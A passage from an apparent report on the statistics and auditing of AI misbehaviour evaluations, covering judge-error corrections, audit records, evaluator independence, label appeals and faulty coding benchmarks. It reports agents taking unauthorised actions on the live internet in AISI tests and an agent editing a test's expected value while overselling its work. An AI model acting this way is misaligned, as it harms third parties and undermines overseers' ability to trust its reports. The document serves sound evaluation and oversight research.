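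Harder tasks would help with part of the problem. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds tasks that would take people far longer and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one new task, models designed evaluations for METR's researchers to score, and the researchers found none of the evaluations useful. Results on such tasks depend on people's judgement even if no model cheats.

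### Actions, runs and models

The unit an analyst counts can also change the result. In July 2026, AISI ran a security challenge in which some agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs. All 19 came from two of the seven models. Some of the counts below are calculated by subtraction from AISI's figures.

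| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 19 |

A newspaper could accurately report that agents took 19 unauthorised actions, that 8% of the 122 runs contained at least one, or that 21% of Mythos 5's runs did. Dividing 19 by 122 to report that 16% of runs contained one would be wrong, because some runs contained several. A team that has to trace and undo the effects needs the number of actions, while someone deciding whether to let Mythos 5 work unattended would learn more from the share of its runs that contained one.

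Even the share of runs is hard to interpret, because the 43 runs were not independent. AISI found that the 19 actions came mainly from one agent's sustained activity, and that later agents found and used instructions and accounts that an earlier one had left online, which made similar behaviour in their runs more likely. Treating the runs as independent gives a 95% interval of about 11% to 35% for Mythos 5, which understates the true uncertainty.

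The conditions were unusual too. UK AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against cyber misuse. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable within the intended scope. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other settings, which would need their own tests. It has since run simulations in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models.

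### Correcting a rate for the judge's mistakes

When a behaviour is much rarer than in AISI's tests, the judge's mistakes can determine almost the whole result. Suppose 10,000 transcripts contain 50 violations, a true rate of 0.5%. Suppose also that an LLM judge catches 85% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of benign transcripts, about as good as METR's best judges at detecting reward hacking in MALT.

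| | Violations | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |
| Flagged | 42.5 | 497.5 | 540 |
| Not flagged | 7.5 | 9,452.5 | 9,460 |

Only about 8% of the flags are correct. An analyst who treats the share of flagged transcripts as the violation rate will report 5.4%, nearly 11 times the true rate.

If the analyst knows how often the judge makes each kind of mistake, a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 can recover the true rate. The flagged share is made up of violations that the judge caught and benign transcripts that it wrongly flagged:

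flagged share = true rate × recall + (1 − true rate) × false positive rate

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

In the example, this is (0.054 − 0.05) / (0.85 − 0.05), or 0.5%. The correction works only because the false positive rate is exactly right.

| False positive rate that the analyst assumes | Corrected violation rate |
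|---|---|
| 4% | 1.7% |
| 5% | 0.5% |
| 6% | Below zero |

An error of one percentage point in the assumed false positive rate more than triples the corrected rate or makes it impossible. Recall matters much less because benign transcripts account for almost all the flags. If the analyst assumes that the judge catches 75% of violations instead of 85%, the corrected rate is still about 0.6%.

The same problem can distort comparisons between models. Suppose a second model also has a true violation rate of 0.5%, but its harmless edits look more suspicious, so the judge wrongly flags 6% of its benign transcripts. The flagged share is then 6.4%. If the analyst corrects this using the 5% false-positive rate measured on the first model, the second model's estimated violation rate is 1.7%, more than three times the first's.

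*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models' accuracy on test questions and found that, in biology, applying the same correction for judge error to both could produce a confident estimate that the more accurate model was the worse one. The paper measures a judge's quality by J, its recall minus its false positive rate, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that can't tell the categories apart. On the biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.38 for one model's answers but only 0.09 for the other's. The lower J is, the more the correction magnifies any difference in the judge's error rates between the two models.

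Fiedler advises teams to measure J separately for each model and publish the difference with a confidence interval before applying the same correction to both. The same concern applies to OpenAI's comparison of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, in which Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity behaviour. That gap shows a similar fall in misbehaviour only if the monitor's mistakes on the two models don't account for much of it.

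### Combining human and automated labels

An analyst usually has to estimate the judge's error rates from human-labelled transcripts. A small labelled set can be enough to correct the judge's result on a much larger set, because the analyst needs to know only how far off the judge is on average, not which transcripts it got wrong.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general method for this. It produces valid confidence intervals without assuming anything about how the automated labeller works. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) gives the formula for an average:

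estimate = average automated label + average of (human label − automated label)

Suppose an automated judge flags violations in 45% of 10,000 transcripts. People label another 1,000 transcripts from the same tests and find violations in 50%, while the judge flags 45% of these too. The judge's rate is 5 percentage points too low on the smaller set, so adding 5 points to its rate on the larger set gives a corrected estimate of 50%.

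In that example, the 1,000 human labels alone would also give 50%. The judge's labels help by reducing the margin of error, but only if the behaviour is common enough. The margins below assume that the judge still catches 85% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of benign transcripts.

| True violation rate | Margin with 1,000 human labels | Margin after adding 10,000 automated labels |
|---|---|---|
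| 50% | ±3.1 points | ±2.2 points |
| 0.5% | ±0.4 points | ±1.4 points |

Adding the automated labels improves the estimate about as much as doubling the number of human labels when violations are common, but makes it worse when they are rare. In the rare case, the judge's false alarms add more noise than its correct flags remove. *PPI++* (2023) notes that the original method can do worse than human labels alone when the automated labels are inaccurate, and adds a weight for the automated labels that is chosen from the data. In the example with rare violations, the best weight would be only about 0.07, and the interval would be only about 3% narrower than with human labels alone.

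Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the Rogan-Gladen correction instead and calculate a confidence interval for the corrected estimate. The interval allows for uncertainty from three limited samples: the transcripts the judge labelled, the violations used to estimate its recall, and the benign transcripts used to estimate its false positive rate. In simulations, this interval contained the true value about 95% of the time, while one that ignored the judge's mistakes almost never did.

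Applying their method to the 50 violations among 10,000 transcripts shows that a precise correction can require a lot of human labelling. Suppose people have labelled 100 violations and 1,800 benign transcripts to measure the judge's error rates. The interval for the violation rate still runs from zero to just under 2%. About five-sixths of the variance comes from uncertainty about the false positive rate, so having the judge label more transcripts would help very little. If people instead labelled 1,900 transcripts chosen at random and ignored the judge, the interval would be roughly 0.2% to 0.8%.

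Lee and colleagues likewise find that human labels alone can be more precise when the true rate is close to 0% or 100%, or when the judge is weak. They tested seven judges on comparisons of chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough to improve on human labels alone, though GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

Which correction to use also depends on how the team chose the transcripts for people to label. Prediction-powered inference, in the form given above, needs a random sample from the same tests. The Rogan-Gladen correction also works with a validation set that contains extra violations, if the judge's error rates are the same there as in the tests. Both need human labels that the team did not use to tune the judge.

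A team that publishes a corrected rate should also give the flagged share, the interval, the judge's recall and false positive rate, and the number of human labels used to estimate each. Readers can then repeat the correction with other assumptions. The intervals are calculated as if the human labels were correct, so they don't cover changes such as the rise in *DisaBench*'s harm rate from 17.5% to 23.6% after adjudication. If a result depends on how the team settled disputes or treated cheating, the team should publish the result under each reasonable rule, as METR did for GPT-5.6 Sol.

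### When reviewers find nothing

When reviewers find no cases, they can still put an upper bound on the true rate. If that rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no cases in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 300 runs, this chance falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so the 95% upper bound is about 1%. This bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs, so lowering it to 1 in 10,000 would require about 30,000 runs without a single case.

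The bound can also help a team use an imprecise judge. In the example with 50 violations, people could read all 540 flagged transcripts, find the 42 or 43 real cases, and then read a random 1,000 of the 9,460 unflagged transcripts. If they found no violations in that sample, the upper bound for the unflagged transcripts would be 0.3%, or about 28 missed cases. The overall violation rate would then be between about 0.4% and 0.7%. This takes 1,540 readings, fewer than the 1,900 human labels needed for the earlier correction, and gives a much narrower range.

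A clean result from a few runs is weak evidence that a model is safe. The five other models in AISI's July tests had no unauthorised actions in a combined 44 runs, or about nine runs each. For a model with nine clean runs, the upper bound on the true rate of unauthorised actions is nearly 30%. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 1 in 35, so these results don't show that any of the five was safer than GPT-5.6 Sol.

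The 1% bound for 300 runs also holds only if reviewers would have noticed every case. If they notice only half, the bound doubles to 2%. Repeating the same tasks also raises the 1% bound. If the 300 runs come from 30 tasks with ten runs each, and runs of the same task are as alike as in the earlier example, they are equivalent to only about 55 independent runs and the bound rises to about 5%.

The tests must also represent the conditions that the decision is about. OpenAI's monitor flagged no cases at the highest severity level. If it had missed nothing and the transcripts were independent, that result would have put the upper bound on the rate of such cases below one in three million, but only for internal coding.

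## What must be kept so that an outsider can check a label?

A system card may report that a model cheated in 1% of its test runs. An outsider who wants to check the labels behind that figure needs an audit record, the material that lets someone else trace a label to its evidence and repeat the decision. Most of this material is easy to save during a review but can be impossible to recover later, because reviewers forget their reasons and developers retire models.

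### Three levels of checking

An outsider can trace a label to its evidence, repeat the decision, or test whether the team selected its transcripts fairly.

An outsider traces a label by reading the transcript passage that the reviewer cited, such as a step where an agent edits a test. This requires only the transcript, the rubric and a reference to the passage, and it lets the outsider quickly find a label that has no evidence to support it.

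To repeat the decision, a second reviewer must label the transcript without knowing the first label, using the same rubric and the same material. Im's judge at first read transcripts with the ends of long tool results missing, so anyone who repeated its work on complete transcripts would have been doing a different task. A mismatch doesn't prove that the first label was wrong. If the original reviewers agreed with each other on 80% of transcripts, it isn't unusual for an outsider to match 78% of their labels, but a match of only 55% is a reason to investigate.

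To check how the published runs were selected, an outsider needs a list of every run the team started, including crashed and discarded runs, with the reason for each exclusion. Suppose a developer ran an agent 1,000 times and published 900 transcripts, 9 of them labelled as cheating. An outsider could trace and repeat all 900 labels without finding a mistake. But if 40 of the 100 unpublished runs involved cheating, the true rate is 4.9% rather than 1%.

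A team can pass all three checks with a bad rubric. Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, distinguishes confirmatory assessments from robustness assessments. A confirmatory assessment examines how a developer carried out its own assessment and whether the conclusions are well supported, while a robustness assessment applies independent methods. An outsider who repeats a label using the developer's rubric is doing a confirmatory assessment, and so reproduces any error in the rubric. Only an outsider who uses a different definition or test is likely to expose such an error.

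### Records for each method

| Method | What to keep | What an outsider can't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Expert review | Cited passage, rubric version, reviewer's role, what the team hid from the reviewer | Whether the reviewer had relevant expertise, or knew the model's name or score |
| Adjudication | Original labels, reasons, new evidence, final decision, dissent | Whether the reviewers agreed or someone overruled them |
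| Severity grading | Score for each component, version of the scale, any override and its reason | Which judgement produced the level |
| LLM judge | Exact model version, prompt, settings, the text it received, raw output | Whether the judge made a mistake or the software misread its answer |

Software can automatically save much of what the last row lists. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout* describes a tool that gives each scan its own directory, which holds the configuration, any errors, a summary and the full results. A result can include the judge's answer, its explanation and references to the messages it relied on.

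The rest of the row matters because, according to the documentation, the function that turns a transcript into text for the judge removes system messages by default. These messages often contain an agent's standing rules, so a judge could be deciding whether an agent broke a rule missing from the text it was given. An outsider with the full transcript would see the rule and might wrongly blame the judge for a poor decision.

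One sample program asks a judge whether a faulty test environment stopped the agent. It records a positive result if the first word of the reply is "yes", and a negative one if the reply doesn't begin with a word. If a judge found a fault but put asterisks around "Yes" to make it bold, the table of results would therefore show no fault. An outsider could discover this error from the full reply, which the program saves, but not from the label alone.

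The record should give the exact version of the judge model, because a developer can change the model behind a general name or withdraw it. If the model has been withdrawn, its raw output is the only evidence of how it chose its labels. Even if it is still available, it may give different labels on a second run, so an outsider should rerun a batch and count how many change.

### A filled-in record

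The table below is a full record for the test-editing run, assuming the team ran its agent 1,000 times in a sandbox and had people read 100 of the transcripts.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Run | Number 417 of 1,000; full transcript of 40 actions; files before and after |
| Selection | One of 100 drawn at random from all runs started; no exclusions |
| Rubric | Version 1.2, fixed on 4 May |
| Passages | Opening instruction; action 23, which changes 12 to 10 in the test; closing message |
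| Hidden from reviewers | Model's name, automated score, LLM judge's label, each other's labels |
| Reviewer A | Software engineer, evaluator's staff. "Cheating": the agent removed the evidence that the code was broken |
| Reviewer B | Contractor, former software tester. "Not cheating": the test could be out of date, and the user left the method open |
| New evidence | Specification, found by a colleague who did not vote: the function returns the number of months in a year |
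| Second vote | A: "cheating". B: "not cheating". Both: the function is still broken and the closing message is overselling |
| Decision | The head of evaluations, who has no role in the release, adopts the evaluator's intent as the test of permission (version 1.3, 20 May). Final label: "cheating". B's label and reason stay on file |
| Severity | Actual harm 0, potential harm 2, reach 0, difficulty of undoing it 0, lack of authorisation 1, concealment 2. Total 5, low. No override. Graded on 12 May |
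| LLM judge | Model J, build of 2 March; prompt version 4; randomness setting 0; full transcript with system message. Raw output: "Action 23 changes the expected value and leaves the function alone. Cheating: yes." |
| Fingerprint | Hash of the record, deposited with an outside body on 21 May |

An outsider could find a problem in this record that they would miss if it contained only the word "low". The team graded severity on 12 May, while the reviewers still disagreed about whether the agent had permission, and gave 1 point for lack of authorisation. Eight days later the head of evaluations decided that it did not have permission, but nobody regraded the run. A second point would raise the run's severity from low to medium.

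B's dissent also lets a reader who prefers AISI's scope-based definition of cheating pick out the runs where a reviewer raised the same objection and recalculate the rate without them.

Most runs need only a short record, because the team can store the rubric, the prompt and the judge's settings once and refer to them by version number, and there is usually no dispute to document. A typical benign run might need its number, two labels, the reviewers' roles and the judge's output.

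### Protection against later changes

Someone who dislikes a label might change it after the result is known, or reword the rubric so that the label looks right. Version numbers make rewording visible if the team never edits an old version and each label cites the version in force at the time. Timestamps show the order of events. A timestamp from an outside service is more convincing than one from the team's own computer, which proves little because the team can set the clock.

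A cryptographic hash lets an outsider check whether a file has changed since the hash was recorded. It is a short string that a standard procedure calculates from the file. With the common procedure SHA-256, the string has 64 characters, and changing a single letter in the file produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. If the team deposits the hash with an outside body in May, an outsider who receives the file in December can recalculate the hash and compare the two. The deposit is essential because a team that holds the only copy of the hash can replace it along with the file.

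Hashes also work for material that the team can't publish. The team can combine the hashes of 10,000 transcripts in pairs, hash each pair, and repeat this until one hash remains, which it publishes. To prove later that a transcript belonged to the original set, the team can show an auditor that transcript and about 14 of the intermediate hashes, which reveal nothing readable about the other transcripts. If a file contains only a short label, such as "cheating" or "benign", anyone can hash the possible labels and see which one matches, so the team should add a long random string to the file before hashing it.

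None of this shows that a record was true when the team made it. A reviewer can invent a reason, and the hash will still match. Hashes also can't reveal runs that the team left out before hashing the records.

An outsider can sometimes detect missing transcripts by counting. In UK AISI's security tests, multiplying the numbers of models, puzzles and attempts gives exactly the 6,390 transcripts it analysed. A team can strengthen this check by registering the number of planned runs before testing. A developer could still run the whole test twice and keep the better set of results. To detect that, an outsider would need records that the testing team doesn't control, such as the usage logs or bills of whoever supplied the model or the computers.

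Transcripts can also be left out by accident during labelling. Inspect Scout lets users finish a scan despite errors on individual transcripts, which can leave some runs unlabelled. The tool reports these errors by default, and a team should publish how many there were. Long transcripts may fail more often than short ones, and the missing labels could then distort the rate.

### What the rules require

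Developers can follow the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones, signatories agree to keep a detailed description of their evaluations and results for at least ten years after a model goes on the market, and to give it to the EU's AI Office on request. They also send the office a report on each model, which should include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The office can ask for more samples.

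The Code covers individual transcripts as well as summary results, although a sample of inputs and outputs needn't include the reviewers' labels or reasons. Five samples can show what a test looks like, but they are too few to check a rate. If one label in ten were wrong, a random sample of five would contain no wrong label 59% of the time. The right to ask for more samples is therefore the stronger provision.

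US guidance has been more general. In 2025, NIST outlined a proposed international standard for testing and evaluating AI systems. It described the standard as an overarching framework and did not expect the draft to prescribe particular methods, because the methods are changing too fast. That is a sensible reason not to specify a sampling procedure, but it applies less to records, since an outsider will want to know which rubric a team applied whatever method it used.

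*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for how model reports should describe chemical and biological tests. It covers what a test measures, how the developer ran it and how the results informed decisions. A public report that follows such a standard can make an evaluation much easier to understand, but it is too short to hold thousands of individual labels.

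Illinois SB 315 relies on independent audits, but "audit" can mean relabelling a sample of transcripts or just reading the developer's summary of its results. Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) treats auditing as one of several closely related kinds of outside assessment, and Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no standard exists for a rigorous audit. Auditors also depend on the developer's records, and they can check little if the developer has saved only the final labels.

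The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside evaluators, sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations in its standard AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026) quotes several of the standard's provisions in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*. The developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator. The evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest, and must publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy. A checklist item covers whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor.

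All of these provisions concern the evaluator or its staff. They help a reader decide whether to trust the organisation, but they don't show who labelled a transcript or why. The provision closest to individual labels is in Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, which was written to be consistent with AEF-1. It bars people from evaluating a developer that they work for or have a significant financial interest in. The policy also discloses that 32% of Transluce's 2025 revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations.

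Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1's checklist has large gaps. It covers only simultaneous employment, so it misses people who have recently left a developer, finished a consulting job there or received an offer from it. In one METR assessment of Anthropic, an evaluator was discussing a job with the company, yet the correct answer on the checklist was "No". METR disclosed the talks, but a less candid evaluator could have given the same answer and said nothing more. The scientific journal PNAS asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. The entry for a reviewer's role in a label's record could close part of the gap by covering recent and prospective employers as well as the current one.

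### Reasons for secrecy

Evaluators can't simply publish every record. The reasons differ, and so do the possible remedies.

Some transcripts are too hazardous to publish in full. If an agent explains how to make a pathogen more dangerous, the public should not see the passage that justifies the label. A team can instead publish the label, the rubric and a harmless summary, and let a vetted specialist trace the label to the full text. Outside specialists already do some similar work. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, though this doesn't necessarily involve checking individual labels.

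Personal data is mainly a problem when evaluators label real conversations, as Transluce did in its study of coding sessions. Removing names and other personal details may be enough to allow publication. But editing a file changes its hash, so the team should hash the original and the edited version separately. Someone with access to both versions can then confirm that the edits removed only those details.

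Publishing a test can also spoil it, because later models may be trained on its tasks and solutions and then score well from memory. METR has published only the part of MALT that uses already public tasks, and has withheld about a third of the set. Outsiders can trace and relabel the published transcripts, which is more than most evaluations allow. But they can't assume that the labels on the withheld transcripts are equally accurate, because public tasks may differ from private ones in difficulty or in how easily an agent can cheat on them.

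NIST (2026) has started a programme that does not publish its test data. Developers can volunteer their models for testing in a sequestered environment, on data they have not seen, with common metrics and scoring. This reduces the risk of leakage and tests all the models under the same conditions. However, a developer that disputes its score has to trust the testers, because it can't look at the data to see what went wrong.

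Trade secrets are the hardest case, because the company that wants secrecy is often the one being assessed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check, but said the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR.

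His argument may be right, but the loss is considerable. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and a second reader is most useful for such evidence. The assessment wasn't mainly about labels on transcripts, but an evaluator who labels secret transcripts would face the same problem.

As a partial remedy, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It has used similar notices before. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR tried to mark every point where it relied on non-public evidence. A team could do the same for labels by publishing a line for each withheld transcript, with its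 run number, label, hash and the reason for withholding it. Readers couldn't trace those labels, but they could count them and see whether, say, most of the severe cases were withheld.

### Employee-like access

Another partial answer is to give the outsider internal access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported in October 2026 that six METR employees had received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. The arrangement is separate from METR's study of research speed. Anthropic is developing three levels of access.

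| Level | Access | Example |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrowly defined investigations | SecureBio |
| Second | More information than at the first level | None named |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | METR |

Even METR still has no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears architecture leaks because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic generally tries to share such details when the stakes justify it. Evaluators seldom need a model's architecture to decide whether an agent cheated in a test. The ban on customer data matters more if they want to check labels on real conversations.

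With this access, METR's staff could check labels from pre-deployment tests in ways that a published record doesn't allow. If Anthropic's risk teams can see abandoned runs, old rubric versions and the original labels, METR's staff should be able to see them too, and could compare the runs Anthropic reported with those it started. They can also ask people questions, and a reviewer may remember why a colleague dropped a category from the rubric even if nobody wrote it down. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that giving auditors a million documents has the same effect as giving them none, because they need access to people above all.

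Chiodo worries that evaluators who work alongside a company's staff, sharing an office and going for drinks with them, will find it difficult to criticise them. The law professor Lilian Edwards calls the setup "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for safeguards such as protection from retaliation and funding that doesn't depend on favourable findings. It also calls for broader access than Anthropic has given, excluding only sensitive data that belongs to customers and other third parties.

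The METR team at Anthropic works in isolation. Even METR colleagues who collaborate with the company on other projects can't see the team's work, so everyone else has to trust six people. The open letter recommends embedding several organisations, which would help if at least two of them had enough access to read the same transcripts. Each could separately label the same random sample, and they could publish only how many transcripts they agreed and disagreed on in each category. Outsiders would then know how repeatable the labels were without Anthropic having to release any transcripts.

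## Who can dispute a label, and what happens then?

An outsider who reads the record of the test-editing run might think the "cheating" label is wrong. They could dispute it on four grounds, each of which needs different evidence.

| What is wrong | Who could raise it | Evidence needed | Example from the test-editing run |
|---|---|---|---|
| The facts | Developer, evaluator, customer who saw the result | Transcript, files, logs | Another program changed the test, not the agent |
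| How the reviewer applied the rubric | Developer, another reviewer, outside evaluator | Rubric version in force, cited passage | The rubric forbids edits only to locked files, and this file was not locked |
| The rubric itself | Anyone who can read it, including regulators and affected people | Cases that it labels wrongly even when applied correctly | It counts the repair of a faulty test as cheating |
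| The choice of cases | Regulator, evaluator, developer | List of all runs, data on real use | Every test used a vague instruction, but customers seldom do |

The remedy for a disputed label depends on what went wrong. Correcting a factual mistake usually changes one label. If a reviewer misapplied the rubric, someone should also check that reviewer's other labels. A faulty rubric can affect every label made with it. If the cases were badly chosen, every label may be right, and the evaluator has to correct only the published rate or the claim based on it.

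Developers can raise most of these disputes easily because they usually have the transcripts and know their own systems. A regulator may be able to demand records. The people a system affects rarely see a transcript, and they can challenge a rubric only if the evaluator has published it.

### Appeals in tests of legal search

A well-documented appeal system for labels comes from tests of legal search software. In a lawsuit, one side may have to hand over every document relevant to a request. The Legal Track of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) tested how well teams could find such documents. *Overview of the TREC 2009 Legal Track* (Hedin, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2009) describes an exercise with 569,034 emails from the energy company Enron and seven requests from an invented lawsuit. Eleven teams submitted 24 sets of results.

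For each request, a senior lawyer called the Topic Authority decided what counted as relevant, and teams could consult this lawyer for up to ten hours. Law students, other volunteers and professional review firms then labelled a sample of documents, following written guidelines. The organisers gave each team all the labels for its requests, along with its provisional scores. A team could appeal any label by submitting written grounds. The Topic Authority's decision on each appeal was final.

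Grossman and Cormack (2011) report in *Inconsistent Assessment of Responsiveness in E-Discovery* that reviewers assessed 49,285 documents. Teams appealed 2,976 of the labels, or about 6%, and the Topic Authorities overturned 2,652 of those, or 89%. OrcaTec (2009), a vendor in the field, reports similar figures for the previous year, when teams appealed 966 of 13,339 labels and won about 80% of the appeals.

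Grossman and Cormack expected most overturned labels to be borderline, but after re-examining samples they concluded that nearly 90% had been clear mistakes by the first reviewer. For example, a contract lawyer had labelled an email irrelevant to a request about destroying documents, although its writer mentioned "shredding" until 11am. About 5% were arguable, and in about another 5% the Topic Authority was clearly wrong. So in most successful appeals, the first reviewer had misapplied the rubric. Neither researcher was a neutral judge, however. Grossman had been one of the Topic Authorities, and Cormack worked at the University of Waterloo, whose team had filed many of the appeals.

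Grossman also reconsidered ten of her own rulings without seeing her earlier decisions. She repeated five, reversed three and called two arguable. Cormack had already found these ten wrong or doubtful, so they can't be used to estimate how often she erred in general, but they show that an expert's final decision can be wrong.

Appeals also exposed a problem with one reviewer, who had labelled 64% of a batch of 501 documents as relevant, while the other batches for that request averaged 9%. The organisers suspected that this person had looked for documents relevant to any of the seven requests. They discarded the whole batch, including labels that nobody had appealed. Because they had assigned documents to batches at random, the remaining batches still gave a fair sample.

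### Appeals from only one side

TREC treated a label as correct if nobody appealed it. Hedin and colleagues acknowledge that if this assumption is false, a team's true score may lie outside the published interval. Teams appealed nothing for five of the 24 sets of results, but for a few others they appealed more than 90% of the labels that conflicted with their own.

The teams that appealed more of these conflicts improved their scores more (correlation 0.86). Appealing may not have caused all of the improvement, because a team that understood the Topic Authority's views would also have been better at choosing which labels to appeal.

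One request asked for communications with financial analysts. One of the two teams appealed nothing, and the other appealed 52 of the reviewers' "relevant" labels and won 50 of the appeals. Neither team appealed any of the 6,860 "not relevant" labels, so any relevant documents among them stayed mislabelled. Hedin and colleagues concluded that the results for this request were unreliable.

Grossman and Cormack estimate that about 95% of the first labels were accurate, partly on the grounds that teams could appeal wrong labels and had an incentive to do so. But on the request about analysts, one team submitted results that conflicted with more than 1,000 labels it did not appeal. The team may have accepted those labels, or it may not have had time to challenge them, so the lack of appeals is weak evidence that the labels were right.

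*Fairness Drift* (2026) found that property tax appeals and the reductions owners win both rise steeply with a home's assessed value. A developer likewise has the most reason to challenge the labels that could harm it most, and little reason to report misbehaviour that reviewers missed.

Correct rulings on appeal can make a reported cheating rate less accurate if nobody appeals the cases that reviewers missed. Suppose an agent cheats in 40 of 1,000 runs. Reviewers find 30 of these, miss 10 and wrongly flag 10 honest runs, so they report a rate of 4%, which happens to be correct. The developer then appeals the 10 wrong flags and wins every appeal, while nobody appeals the 10 missed cases. The reported rate falls to 3%.

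Hedin and colleagues concluded that adjudication should depend less on participants' initiative. Webber, Oard and colleagues (2010), in *Assessor error in stratified evaluation*, proposed that an authority instead check a sample of labels so that analysts could estimate the error rate. In the invented example, a random sample of 200 of the 960 runs labelled honest would contain about two of the missed cases, enough to reveal the problem but too few to measure it precisely.

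Even one-sided appeals can disprove a claim about quality. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026), which concerns content moderation, argues that appeals data are too biased to estimate an error rate but can still set a lower bound on it. If few people appeal, the bound is low but still valid. In TREC, the 2,652 overturned labels were 5.4% of those assessed. Even if a tenth of those rulings were wrong or arguable, at least 4.8% of the sample's labels were mistaken. The appeals would therefore disprove a claim that reviewers were 97% accurate on that sample, but they couldn't prove that reviewers were 94% accurate. Mistaken rulings could make the bound too high, so the paper advises platforms to have someone re-judge a sample of successful appeals without knowing the outcome.

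### When the rubric is a faulty test

Appealing labels one at a time is slow if the rubric is wrong. Coding benchmarks have this problem because their rubric is a set of software tests. A solution is labelled "solved" if it passes the tests and "failed" if it doesn't, so a faulty test can mislabel a correct solution every time.

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems taken from real software projects. OpenAI created it in 2024 by having three engineers independently review each candidate problem and removing those with unfair tests or unclear descriptions. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported that many faults had survived this review. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as the replacement, but later found serious faults in that one too.

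| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Problems in the set | 500 | 731 (public part) |
| Reason for closer review | o3 did not consistently solve them in 64 attempts | An automated filter flagged them |
| Problems reviewed closely | 138 | 286 |
| Engineers per problem | At least six | Five |
| Judged faulty | At least 82 | 200 in the agents' review, 249 in the engineers' |
| Share of those reviewed | At least 59.4% | 70% or 87% |
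| Share of the whole set | At least 16.4% | 27.4% or 34.1% |

The 59.4% figure covers only the 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that OpenAI audited. OpenAI chose them because a strong model had trouble with them, and a test that rejects correct solutions causes that kind of trouble. If the other 362 problems were all sound, 16.4% of the full set would be faulty. The true share could be higher, since the audit didn't cover those 362. In particular, the audit was unlikely to find tests that accept incomplete solutions, because a model would usually pass them.

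In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests demanded details that the description had not specified. One test needed a function called "get_annotation", which the description did not mention, so a working solution that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features nobody had asked for. A model that failed all 82 faulty problems and solved every other one would score 83.6%, not far above the leading score of 80.9%. Some successes were doubtful too. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them showed that it knew a required detail from the software's release notes.

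For the later audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes two reviews of the 286 flagged tasks. In one, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, engineers formed their own view of each task before they saw the automated analysis. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks in the whole public set are broken, a figure between the two results. This estimate counts the 445 unflagged tasks as sound, so the true share is higher if the filter missed broken tasks.

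The engineers found more problems than the agents did, especially tests that covered too little of the requested feature. They named this the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro.

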